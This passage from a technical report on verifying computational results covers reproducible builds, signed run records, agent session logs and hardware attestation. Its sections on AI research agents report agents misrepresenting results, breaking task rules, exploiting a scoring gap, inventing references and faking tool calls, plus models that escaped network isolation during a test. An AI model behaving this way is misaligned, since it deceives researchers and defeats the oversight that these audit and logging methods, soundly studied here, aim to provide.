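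Many laboratories share their software as a Docker image, a snapshot of a program with the libraries and settings it needs. A text file called a Dockerfile contains the instructions for building the image. The problems that the two Docker studies found would affect a laboratory's Dockerfile in the same way, although neither study looked specifically at research software.

Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tested Docker under easier conditions, building each project twice with the same tools on one system. Only 30 of the 1,123 projects that built gave identical images. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 pairs identical, for a total of about 21%. The remaining pairs often differed in their system logs (43%) or in their caches and databases (37%), all of which a Dockerfile can delete during the build.

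Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, rebuilt images after a much longer gap. All 5,298 builds had worked in 2023, but 28% failed this time. They could compare just over 1,100 of their rebuilds with the original images from an online registry. None had the same digest as its original, and only four had identical files. In half of the pairs whose packages they could list, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. For the binding laboratory, that might mean a new release of the numerical library and a slightly different K.

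The same paper reviewed 60 publications on Docker, many of them about scientific computing, and found that few of their claims that Docker makes research reproducible were supported by evidence. Following the published advice, such as pinning versions, explained only a small part of the differences between images. The laboratory should therefore deposit the finished image and its digest, not only the Dockerfile, so that readers can run the image without rebuilding it. It could also build the image with Nix or Guix, which would give readers a better chance of rebuilding it later.

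### SLSA levels and build provenance

Software that nobody can rebuild exactly can still come with evidence of its origin. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the OpenSSF, defines levels of assurance for the build provenance that GitHub and npm attach to packages. SLSA's *Build* page gives three levels above zero:

- **Level 1** requires provenance that shows how someone built the package. It helps people to find mistakes, but it needs no signature, so anyone could forge it.
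- **Level 2** requires a hosted build service, not a developer's own computer, to generate and sign the provenance. Anyone who alters the package afterwards can't make the signed record match.
- **Level 3** also requires the service to protect the build while it runs. Separate builds must not be able to influence each other, and the project's own build scripts must not be able to reach the key that signs the provenance.

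Suppose the laboratory's fitting program has Level 3 provenance. A reader can verify a signed statement that GitHub's service compiled a certain revision of fit.c and produced a file with digest 5d0e. This takes seconds and works even if the build is not reproducible. But the reader has to trust GitHub, because an intruder who controlled the build service could compile altered source code and sign a statement naming the original.

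With a reproducible build, the reader can check the result by compiling fit.c or by comparing the results of several rebuilders, so no single builder has to be honest. The check takes more work, however, and is possible only if the source code and every dependency are still available.

The two methods work well together. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* uses the term "verified reproducible" for software whose provenance two or more independent build platforms have corroborated. An intruder would then have to compromise every platform. This helps because, as SLSA's draft *build env track basics* explains, build platforms have so many interconnected layers that fully securing one is very difficult. Running the build inside trusted hardware can reduce the number of layers a reader has to trust.

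### Faulty source code and faulty compilers

A reproducible build shows that a program matches its source, but the source may be wrong. Suppose clean.csv gives concentrations in nanomolar, but fit.c treats them as micromolar. Every rebuilder would get the digest 5d0e, and every copy of the program would report K as 42 micromolar, a thousand times too high. Levsen similarly points out that insecure software remains insecure even if its build is reproducible. Identical programs may also produce different results, because graphics processors (GPUs) can return slightly different numbers on each run.

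It can also be unclear which source code to rebuild from. In 2024 a developer found a backdoor that one of the maintainers of xz, a widely used compression program, had planted in it. A script needed to activate the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so rebuilding from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Only a rebuild from the repository could have exposed the difference, and that requires knowing which revision the release came from. *VCAligner*, a study that Reproducible Builds summarised in July 2026, found that looking up a release by its version label failed for about 15% of 2,984 popular PyPI packages.

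Ken Thompson described a harder problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker modifies a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. A second change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker then deletes the malicious lines from the compiler's source code, but every new compiler that the infected one builds from the clean source is still infected. Rebuilders who use that compiler all get the same infected program, so their digests match.

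The programmer David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose people suspect compiler A, which its developers made by having an earlier copy of A compile A's source code:

1. A tester compiles A's source code with an unrelated compiler, which gives a program B. Its bytes differ from A's, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should do the same job.
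2. The tester compiles A's source code again, this time with B, which gives a program C.
3. The tester compares C with A. If A does only what its source code describes, the two should be identical.

If A contains Thompson's trick, C will differ from A, because C comes from a compiler without the trick. The test works only if A's source code builds reproducibly and the unrelated compiler does not contain the same trick.

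Bootstrapping starts with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, instead of a large ready-made compiler. Developers use that program to build a slightly more capable tool, and continue until they have a modern compiler. Since 2023, Guix has built its packages from a chain that starts with a 357-byte program. Reproducible Builds describes pnut, a C compiler by Laurent Huberdeau that can be built using only readable source files and a standard command-line shell. An attacker would have difficulty tampering with all of the many independent shells.

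Guix still uses a prebuilt copy of the programming language Guile to run the build steps, and each step runs on an existing operating system and processor. An attacker who controlled any of these could interfere with the build. The danger is small for a binding measurement, since anyone who wanted a different K would find it much easier to change the readings.

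## Signed records of experiments and of AI research agents

A reproducible build can show that the laboratory's fitting program matches fit.c, but not that anyone ran the program to get 42 nM. The authors could have run it on different readings, or typed the number into the paper without running anything. Signed in-toto links can show how the number was produced only if a machine outside the authors' control performs each step, and many researchers run their analyses on their own computers. Some newer tools therefore record a run as it happens and have an outside service sign the record.

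### How K-Veritas records a run

Mamadou Keita and Christopher Homan, of the Rochester Institute of Technology, built K-Veritas and describe it in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. The researcher types *kveritas run* in front of the usual command and changes nothing in the code. K-Veritas then does the following:

1. It hashes the source files.
2. It starts the program, copies everything the program prints, and picks out results such as an accuracy or a value of K.
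3. It samples the use of the processor, memory, graphics processor and disk every second. These measurements are called telemetry.
4. When the program ends, it hashes the source files again to detect changes during the run.
5. It computes one SHA-256 digest over the whole record and sends only that digest to a signing service.
6. The service signs the digest with a private key that the author never holds, and returns the signature.

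The researcher gets a signed PDF report and an archive of the source code. Anyone can verify the report with the same program or on a website, without contacting the researcher. The data stay on the researcher's computer. The researcher can also withhold files from the archive, but the record still contains their digests.

K-Veritas also notifies the service each time a run ends, including failed or interrupted runs. The final report gives the number of runs and how many the author kept.

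### A published record

Keita and Homan's main example is a small language-model training run from October 2026. Someone used llama2.c, a compact open-source training program, to train a model with 15 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. These are some of the entries in the signed record:

| Entry | Value | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1, which the author kept | See whether there were other recorded attempts |
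| Duration | 2 hours 23 minutes | Judge whether the training could take that long |
| Result | Loss of 1.1907 on the validation data | Compare it with the number in the paper |
| Processor time | 8,580 seconds | Confirm that the computer was working throughout |
| Graphics processor | Peak use of 99% | Confirm that it did heavy computation |
| Source files | 66, none changed during the run | Match them with the archived code |
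| Training data | 50 files withheld, with digests | Confirm that another copy of the data is the same |

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. If the author published a loss of 1.09, a reviewer could see that it differs from the record. Changing the record to match would invalidate the signature.

The record also has a coherence score of 0.50, which K-Veritas rates as coherent. This score measures whether the telemetry readings rise and fall together, as they should if a single computation causes them all. The number of telemetry samples is not proportional to the length of the run. This record has 7,200 samples, where one per second would give about 8,580, but a record of a run lasting five and a quarter minutes has 3,136. Keita and Homan do not explain the difference.

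Telemetry is of little use for short runs. Another published record, of an evaluation that took 1.8 seconds, has eight samples and shows no measurable processor time. The report describes the telemetry as insufficient to judge. The binding laboratory's curve fit would probably finish even faster. A one-line script that printed "K = 42" would leave much the same telemetry as the real fit, and a reader could tell them apart only by reading the archived code.

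### The formal property

Keita and Homan call their goal experiment nonrepudiation, meaning that the author cannot later alter or deny what the computation produced. Let R be the record that K-Veritas made during the run, and suppose a cheat presents a different record, R′. The property is:

Pr[R′ passes the check and R′ ≠ R] ≤ p(forged signature) + p(hash collision)

A false record can pass only if the cheat forges the service's signature or finds two records with the same digest. The probability of either is practically zero for the algorithms that K-Veritas uses.

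The formula compares the cheat's record with the one K-Veritas made, but it does not compare either record with what the computer actually did. K-Veritas runs on the author's machine, and the service receives only a 64-character digest. If an author could modify a copy of the program to hash an invented record, the service could not detect this from the digest.

### Ways to cheat

The simplest fraud is to change a number in the paper, or to make one up without running anything. A reviewer who compares the paper with the signed record will notice either. Edits to the training log after the run are also detectable, because the signed record includes a digest of everything the program printed.

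Selective reporting is harder to prevent. An author who fits the curve ten times under K-Veritas can't hide nine of the runs, because the service receives a notice as each run ends. But the author could do the fits without K-Veritas, choose the settings that gave 42 nM, and then record only a run with those settings. Keita and Homan acknowledge this gap and say registering the plan in advance would narrow it.

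A fake training loop is a script that keeps the computer busy while it prints numbers that somebody chose beforehand. Telemetry exposes crude fakes, such as when someone reports heavy training on a graphics processor that was idle. But an author could run the real training and change one line so that the program prints a better result, and the telemetry would be genuine. A reader would have to find that line in the archived code, and the author might have withheld the file. Keita and Homan therefore seem too optimistic when they argue that a convincing fake takes most of the work of real research.

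A tampered operating system, a virtual machine or malicious firmware can feed false telemetry to K-Veritas. A program cannot reliably detect this from inside the machine, so Keita and Homan plan to add hardware attestation. Someone who stole the service's signing key could produce a valid report for anything.

The paper also promotes Keita and Homan's own tool, K-Veritas. They themselves named it the "official" implementation, and in their comparison with checklists, code review and other existing practices it is the only option with every listed property. The public registry held 43 records when they wrote, and they report no attempt by anyone to defeat the system. Their requirements are still sensible for any tool of this kind, especially that the author should not hold the signing key.

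### Recording an agent's session

An AI agent may work for hours, reading files, writing scripts and starting other agents. K-Veritas has a separate mode for such sessions. Its goal is what Keita and Homan call agent nonrepudiation, meaning that nobody can later deny or change what happened, which agent did it, or in what order.

The operator first decides which kinds of action the log must include, such as running a tool, writing a file or starting another agent. The service signs an opening entry that fixes this list. Each later action becomes an entry with a link:

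link = SHA-256(this entry + the previous link)

An invented session in the binding laboratory might produce this log, with the links cut to four characters:

| Entry | Who | Action | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signing service | Opens the session | a0e1 |
| 1 | Main agent | Reads plate.csv (9f3c) | 5c77 |
| 2 | Main agent | Starts sub-agent 1 | e2b9 |
| 3 | Sub-agent 1 | Runs clean.py (77ab) and writes clean.csv (c210) | 18d4 |
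| 4 | Main agent | Runs the fit and writes fit.json (e85d) | 90fa |

At the end of the session, the service signs the last link, 90fa. If the operator later deletes entry 3, or changes it so that the main agent appears to have cleaned the data, the recomputed last link no longer matches 90fa, and the check reports the first entry that doesn't fit. Entry 2 names the sub-agent, so a reader can also tell which agent started which, even if many worked at once.

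K-Veritas writes each log entry before the action takes effect. Otherwise, an agent could delete an inconvenient plate file and crash before the log recorded the deletion. With this order, a crash can at worst leave an entry for an action that never happened. Instructing the agent to keep a log is not enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip an entry.

The log records only the actions on the operator's list. If the list covers tool use, and one tool starts a script that reads 40 plates and keeps three, the log may contain a single entry for all of that. The log is also vulnerable until the service signs the last link. Hashing requires no secret key, so someone who controlled the computer could rewrite the log and recompute every link before the session closed. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that reduces this risk by including the latest link in each request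 the agent makes to an outside service. Those services then hold independent evidence of what the log contained at the time.

### Agentic Process Evidence and Traxia

A session log doesn't show which published result came out of the session. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a format that links a result to the session logs behind it. They work at JFrog, which sells tools for storing and distributing software, and their main example is a change to a program's code. Once the change is complete, a recording program signs an in-toto statement containing the digest of each session log that contributed to the change. The statement can also list the models and tools the agents used, the person responsible and any human reviewers.

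For the binding laboratory, the subject of the statement could be fit.json. If a tool later turned out to be faulty, the laboratory could find the affected results by searching for every session that used it. A repository could also refuse any file without valid evidence.

The recording program can receive a report of each event as it happens from the harness, which is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. It can also read the harness's own transcript, or use a proxy that records the traffic between the agent, its model and its tools. Each method misses any activity that does not pass through it.

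Kainan and Hershman also require the log store and the signing key to be out of reach of the agent's tools. An incident in July 2026 shows why. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Agentic Process Evidence is so far only a design, and its paper reports no results from using it.

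*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a platform where AI agents publish and review scientific papers. Each agent signs its claims, step-by-step reasoning and sources with its own private key. It also has a record of its model's versions, in which each entry contains the digest of the previous one. An agent gets a "Verified" badge if its base model is open-source and the platform can check the model's origin. If the model is proprietary, a named person has to vouch for the record, and the badge is "Attested". Both badges concern the model's origin, not the quality of its research.

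Agentic Process Evidence prevents the agent from accessing the signing key, while in Traxia the agent signs the records it writes. A Traxia signature can show which agent published a line of reasoning and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the agent did the work.

The platform also gives each paper a score:

score = 0.4 × confidence + 0.35 × reproducibility + 0.25 × completeness of the reasoning

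Confidence is the average of the values that the agent assigns to its own claims, and reproducibility is 0.5 until someone tries to replicate the work. Dogah's example, a study of social media use and depression among Ghanaian students, scores 0.743. An agent that invented a study, wrote out every reasoning step and claimed 90% confidence would score 0.785. Dogah anticipates such gaming and plans to counter it with adversarial reviewers and reputation penalties. Some parts exist as a prototype, but there are no empirical results yet. Dogah leaves open how to handle a false registration by someone with a dishonest attester.

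### Linking claims to evidence

A complete and honest log of an agent's actions may still not support the paper's claims. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Sakana's AI Scientist, which was asked to reduce the computing resources used in training without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate but used more resources, and its paper presented this as improved training efficiency. An action log could have recorded every run correctly without exposing the error.

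Rasheed and colleagues argue that each important claim should link to specific evidence. They propose measuring how many claims have such links, whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort a reader needs to check the claims. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) similarly treats a log of prompts and tool calls as necessary but not sufficient.

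Google has built a research system on this principle. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, call the principle Chain-of-Evidence and apply it to four kinds of claim:

- **Citations** must refer to a real work and describe it correctly.
- **Numbers** must come from a recorded output.
- **Descriptions of methods** must match the code.
- **Conclusions** must follow from claims that already have support.

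As ScientistOne drafts a paper, it tags each factual statement with its source, such as a line in the experiment log. Ordinary code checks that the source exists and that the main score matches. Language models then look for exaggerations and contradictions, and the system rewrites or removes unsupported statements. A final check compares each number with its tagged line and accepts differences of up to 5%, so "K = 42 nM" would pass even if the logged value were 44 nM. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed this check, and Meng and colleagues found at most four real errors among the other 12.

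They also audited 75 papers, 15 from ScientistOne and 15 from each of four other systems. All five systems used the same language model and worked on the same five problems in computer systems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data across a cloud network. For each paper, they re-ran the code to check the reported score, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched scholarly databases for every reference, and used language models to compare the method section with the code.

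| System | Score confirmed | Code broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

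The score check leaves out one of the five problems because its score depends on the speed of the computer.

Some of the errors were misplaced numbers like those Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39 from a different experiment in the same session, although its submitted code scored 22.79. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the re-run, but its method section described an algorithm that the code did not contain. Re-running the code would not reveal this mismatch, as *Beyond the Text* (2026) also points out.

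The comparison favors ScientistOne in some ways. The team that built it also designed the audit and adapted the other systems to the tasks. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 on rule-breaking or method descriptions, because it was designed for a different kind of task. The table also understates ScientistOne's rule-breaking. One of its programs exploited a gap in the scoring software, but the audit didn't count this as a violation because only one of the five AI judges noticed it and a majority had to agree.

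ScientistOne's one paper that did not match its code described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a simple routing procedure that never called a language model. In *Science One Framework*, Google's announcement of the work, Meng and Pfister (2026) instead attribute "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" to the competing systems.

ScientistOne's links between claims and evidence have no cryptographic guarantee. The tags are ordinary text that ScientistOne removes from the finished paper, and Meng and colleagues describe no signature on the log behind them. Someone could change a logged value from 60 nM to 42 nM and make a false claim pass. K-Veritas, by contrast, would detect a change to the signed log but not a sentence that describes the log wrongly. A laboratory could combine the two methods by signing the log when the run ends and adding the digest of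 the relevant entry to each tag.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker for papers without tags. It searches the agent's files for each reported number and uses the surrounding words to judge whether it has found the right source. It also tests nearby decoy numbers to see whether a match could be a coincidence. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest did have a proper source, so a failed check is a reason for a person to review the claim, not evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same evidence found more of the correct claims but also accepted about three times as many misplaced numbers.

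### Why the observer must be outside the agent's reach

All of these checks depend on a log, which the harness usually writes. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a second model, from another company, also found none.

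They then tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to the log of aider, a coding harness, and making the harness falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness falsified the records before it computed the hashes.

Logs can also be incomplete even when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found missing calls of this kind in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one company's model.

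Careful reading often failed to detect altered logs. In a test with one alteration in each of 115 logs, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

The solution that worked was a second record kept outside the harness. One part logged all traffic between the harness and the model, and another logged every program that started and every file that changed. Simple rules then compared this record with the harness's log to find entries missing from either one. The comparison caught all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

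An agent's own log is also insufficient as a matter of logic. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories that leave the same records. Suppose the laboratory claims that its agent fitted the curve only once. This is true in one history, but in the other the agent fitted it ten times and logged only the last fit. The signed log is identical in both, so any check that reads only the log must give the same answer, and "confirmed" would be wrong in the second. Signatures and hash chains do not help, because they protect only the entries that exist. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors agent logs on a blockchain, acknowledges the same limit and explicitly does not promise that every event reaches the recorder.

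A claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. If the fitting server, which the agent does not control, has a record of a second fit, the claim is false even if other records are missing. Confirming it requires a complete list of fits from the server. Zhao and colleagues recommend settling such matters before anyone looks at the records. The laboratory would state the rule, the period it covers, which records will decide the matter and who writes them. It could promise, for example, that the paper lists every fit to plate 9f3c in March, and name the fitting server's log as the deciding record. If part of the March log were lost and the rest agreed with the paper, the right verdict would be "undecidable".

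An outside observer can also miss falsified results. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues had the harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the traffic log contained the false result as well. The other part of the ledger still revealed the change in all 11 affected runs, because it had recorded the exit code, a number that programs return to show whether they succeeded. But the ledger doesn't record what a program prints. If the fitting program printed "K = 44" as the last step of a session and the harness logged "K = 42", the ledger would show only that the program had finished normally.

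Whoever operates the ledger could also rewrite it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator keeps it on its own systems. Dai and colleagues could check the ledger against an independent copy because the company that supplied the model had stored all 708 calls from one set of runs, and every call matched exactly. A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers has no such copy, so its readers have to trust either whoever runs the ledger or hardware that can attest to the software running on it.

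## Hardware-attested execution

An outside record of an agent's actions is only as reliable as the computer that keeps it. K-Veritas, for example, signs a digest that the author's own machine computed. Some processors can provide stronger evidence by running a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to inspect or change, and signing a statement of which program is running there.

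Chip makers now sell TEEs mainly for cloud computing, where customers run software on other people's machines. Intel's SGX, an early version, protects a single program, part of which developers must rewrite to use it. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system and shares a physical machine with others. Ordinary software runs in these confidential virtual machines with few or no changes. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it does not release, so an administrator who reads that memory sees only encrypted data. The administrator can still switch the virtual machine off or refuse to start it.

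### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the drug from the binding laboratory reaches a small clinical trial. A hospital holds patients.csv, which lists the drug level in each patient's blood and whether the patient improved. Ana's script trial.py estimates the level at which half the patients improve. The hospital can't publish patients.csv, so readers can't repeat the analysis. The laboratory therefore rents a confidential virtual machine from a cloud company, runs trial.py there and publishes the result with proof of which code produced it.

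*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the IETF's common framework for remote attestation. It defines the roles in such a proof.

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The confidential virtual machine |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the values it expects | A checking service run by the journal |
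| Relying party | Decides whether to act on the verifier's answer | The journal's editor |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the expected values | Whoever prepared the virtual machine's software |

The exchange would go like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which here begins 8841.
2. The cloud company starts the virtual machine. The processor hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to trial.py, and combines the digests into one number, called the measurement. Here it is 61d7.
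3. The virtual machine runs trial.py, then asks the processor for a report and passes it the nonce.
4. The processor signs the measurement, its own firmware version and the nonce with its attestation key, a private key that is supposed to stay inside the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker. It also checks that the measurement is one it expects and that the nonce is the one it sent.
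6. The verifier tells the editor whether the report passed.

The processor computes the measurement by repeating one operation for each layer:

new measurement = hash(old measurement + digest of the next layer)

The final value therefore depends on every layer and on their order. If Ana changed one character of trial.py, the result would no longer be 61d7.

Something outside trial.py has to compute its digest, because a modified program can report the digest of the original, as Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias (2024) explain in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing*. In their system, a TEE-protected component checks a signing tool, and signing takes less than 400 milliseconds.

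The measurement 61d7 is useful only if someone can connect it to readable source code. The software in the virtual machine therefore needs a reproducible build, so that anyone can rebuild it and compute the measurement. *They don't care about this*, a study of 115 TEE deployments, argues that only a reproducible build can guarantee this connection. Otherwise, a verifier can only compare the vendor's number with another number from the same vendor.

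The nonce shows the journal that the processor made the report after the journal asked, not months earlier with an older version of the software. A reader in 2035 gets no such assurance because they did not choose the nonce, a difficulty that is particular to science. The journal could sign its verdict at the time, so that later readers rely on the journal. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because a traveller also shows a document that an authority issued after its own checks. Alternatively, the laboratory could use as the nonce a random value that a public service publishes every minute, and then get a trusted timestamp on the report. The report must date from between those two times. The virtual machine's own clock is not a suitable substitute, because in many TEEs the clock is outside the protected area.

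### Binding the data to the report

The measurement covers the software loaded at the start, not the files it reads later. If Ana ran the approved trial.py on 300 invented patients, the report would still contain the correct measurement and nonce and a genuine signature.

The processor's report has a field for this purpose, which the software in the virtual machine can fill with up to 64 bytes of its own. The software first writes a short record of the run:

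- program: trial.py, digest 58b1
- input: patients.csv, digest 3be8
- output: result.json, digest f02c

The program then fills the report's 64-byte field with the SHA-256 digest of the record of its input and output (32 bytes) and the nonce (32 bytes). The processor's signature therefore covers the input and output as well as the program. If anyone later swaps the patient file or edits the result, the record will no longer match the report.

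*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a similar chain when several parties give private inputs to a language model. The TEE signs a digest of each input and a statement about the model. It then signs one more digest that covers the prompt, both of those earlier signatures and the model's answer:

signature = Sign(hash(prompt, signed inputs, signed model, answer))

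If anyone changes an input, the last signature and everything that depends on it become invalid.

But a digest only identifies a file. If Ana supplied the invented patients, the record would correctly give the digest of the invented file, and readers who cannot see either file could not tell that it was not the digest of the real data. The hospital therefore has to publish its own signed statement that 3be8 is the digest of the trial data it holds.

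The hospital also has to decide whether to send the data, which makes it a relying party too in the terms of RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.). The RFC lists this use, in which the holder of confidential records releases them only to a machine that has passed attestation. The build system Kettle has a procedure for private source code that would also work for patients.csv. The hospital sends a nonce, and the virtual machine creates a key pair for an encrypted connection and returns a report that covers the public key and the nonce. After checking the report, the hospital sends the file over that connection, which ends inside the virtual machine, so the cloud company handles only encrypted data. A second report after the run covers the result.

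This arrangement also lets the hospital say how many times the analysis was run, as long as each run requires the hospital to release the file. That count is useful because each attestation report is valid by itself, so an author can run the analysis ten times and publish only the best result.

Someone must still read trial.py before the hospital approves it, because a script that prints every patient's record would also get a valid report. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* adds a second model that judges whether the answer reveals private inputs, and attests to the verdict. The attestation shows which model made the judgment, but not whether the judgment was right. *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens* (2026) ties each permission to specific code. In its prototype, which uses Intel SGX, a token holder can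 run an approved Python program on a sealed dataset. The main delay is starting a protected environment for each new pool of data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies TEEs to AI systems that assess research proposals. It notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the TEE, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the chip maker's attestation service.

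### Confidential GPUs and their cost

Analyses that use large AI models run mostly on graphics processors, which have their own memory. NVIDIA's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips therefore have a confidential mode that works with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Google Cloud rents out H100s in this mode with Intel TDX virtual machines.

Data must be encrypted whenever they pass between the CPU and GPU, so the slowdown depends on how much data a program transfers. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found these transfers were an important source of delay, and other work in which loading a different model took longer in confidential mode.

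Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran language models on the same server with confidential mode on and off. In confidential mode, the B200 processed 1% to 3% less text per second on a well-configured system and 30% to 40% less with standard software. They attribute the larger loss to settings that an operator can change. Calculation speed on the GPU itself, energy use and available memory did not change. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they also report the larger loss, which most users would see at first.

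This would hardly slow Ana's script, which makes one pass through a small file and needs no GPU. The larger burden for a laboratory is probably preparing a reproducible virtual machine and agreeing with the hospital on what may run in it.

### Attested builds

A TEE can also run a compiler. Readers can then check which source code a program came from without rebuilding it and without trusting the company that runs the build service. In *Attestable Builds*, Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) describe a system that works as follows:

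1. A server starts a fresh TEE from a public software image that has a known measurement.
2. A small observer program inside the TEE opens a sandbox for the build.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and sends its digest to the observer. The observer accepts this digest only once, before any of the project's own code runs.
4. The build runs in the sandbox, which sends the observer the digest of the finished program.
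5. The observer requests a signed report that covers the image, the source code and the finished program, and the server publishes the report in a transparency log.

The sandbox is necessary because the hardware measures only what loads at the start. A build can run any code in the project, so without a sandbox, a malicious build script could replace the recorded digest of the source code. The same precaution makes sense for trial.py, especially if an AI agent wrote it. The script should not be able to tamper with the program that hashes patients.csv, or it could read one file and record the digest of another. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that their design can also attest a benchmark's accuracy scores, which is close to attesting a scientific result.

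They tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with eleven programs, including five Debian packages that nobody had managed to build reproducibly. Starting the TEE took about 42 seconds, which the times below leave out:

| Build | No TEE | TEE, standard sandbox | TEE, stricter sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven programs | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |
| The compiler Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
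| The text editor NeoVim | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

NeoVim probably built faster in the standard sandbox because the TEE keeps all its files in memory. Hugenroth and colleagues also used a security protocol checker to show that, if the TEE is sound, an attacker could not alter the source code, the result or the image undetected.

Kettle is a newer system from Confidential.ai, for confidential virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe how it writes the build provenance as an in-toto statement in SLSA's format and puts the statement's digest in the processor's report. The report takes the place of the usual signature, so no build service has to guard a signing key. A reader's software makes three checks:

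- The report has a valid signature, an expected measurement and the right nonce.
- The digest in the report matches the provenance file.
- The digest in the provenance file matches the program.

All of this takes place on the reader's own computer. Kettle also lets readers work out what measurement to expect, a problem Hugenroth and colleagues left for later. Its releases build reproducibly, so anyone can recreate the software image and compute its measurement.

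Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox, though Arko and Asad plan one. They emphasize that a build script can't reach the attestation key, but a script that took control of the virtual machine could probably get the processor to sign a report on a false provenance file anyway. Their paper gives no measurements of speed or cost.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) adapts the idea to code that its owner won't publish. The build report contains only digests of the source code and settings, and the measurement of the finished program. Later attested checks refer to that measurement. A company could use this to show a journal that its private analysis program had passed certain tests. The journal would have to trust the tests, since it could not read the code.

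### Physical attacks on memory

Hardware attestation depends on the attestation key staying secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that put the key at risk. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm Synkhronix |
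| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, used in newer servers |
| What the interposer did | Redirected memory accesses | Recorded encrypted traffic | Recorded encrypted traffic |
| Protections affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The processor's memory encryption is built for speed and always encrypts the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, so researchers who recorded the memory traffic could work out which ciphertext stood for which value. It also does not reliably detect changes to memory. According to Intel (2025), this kind of encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data.

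The attackers needed access to the server's motherboard, but their equipment was inexpensive. KU Leuven put the cost of the Battering RAM device at less than 50 euros and said that data center maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The TEE.fail equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) adds that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system kernel and takes about three minutes.

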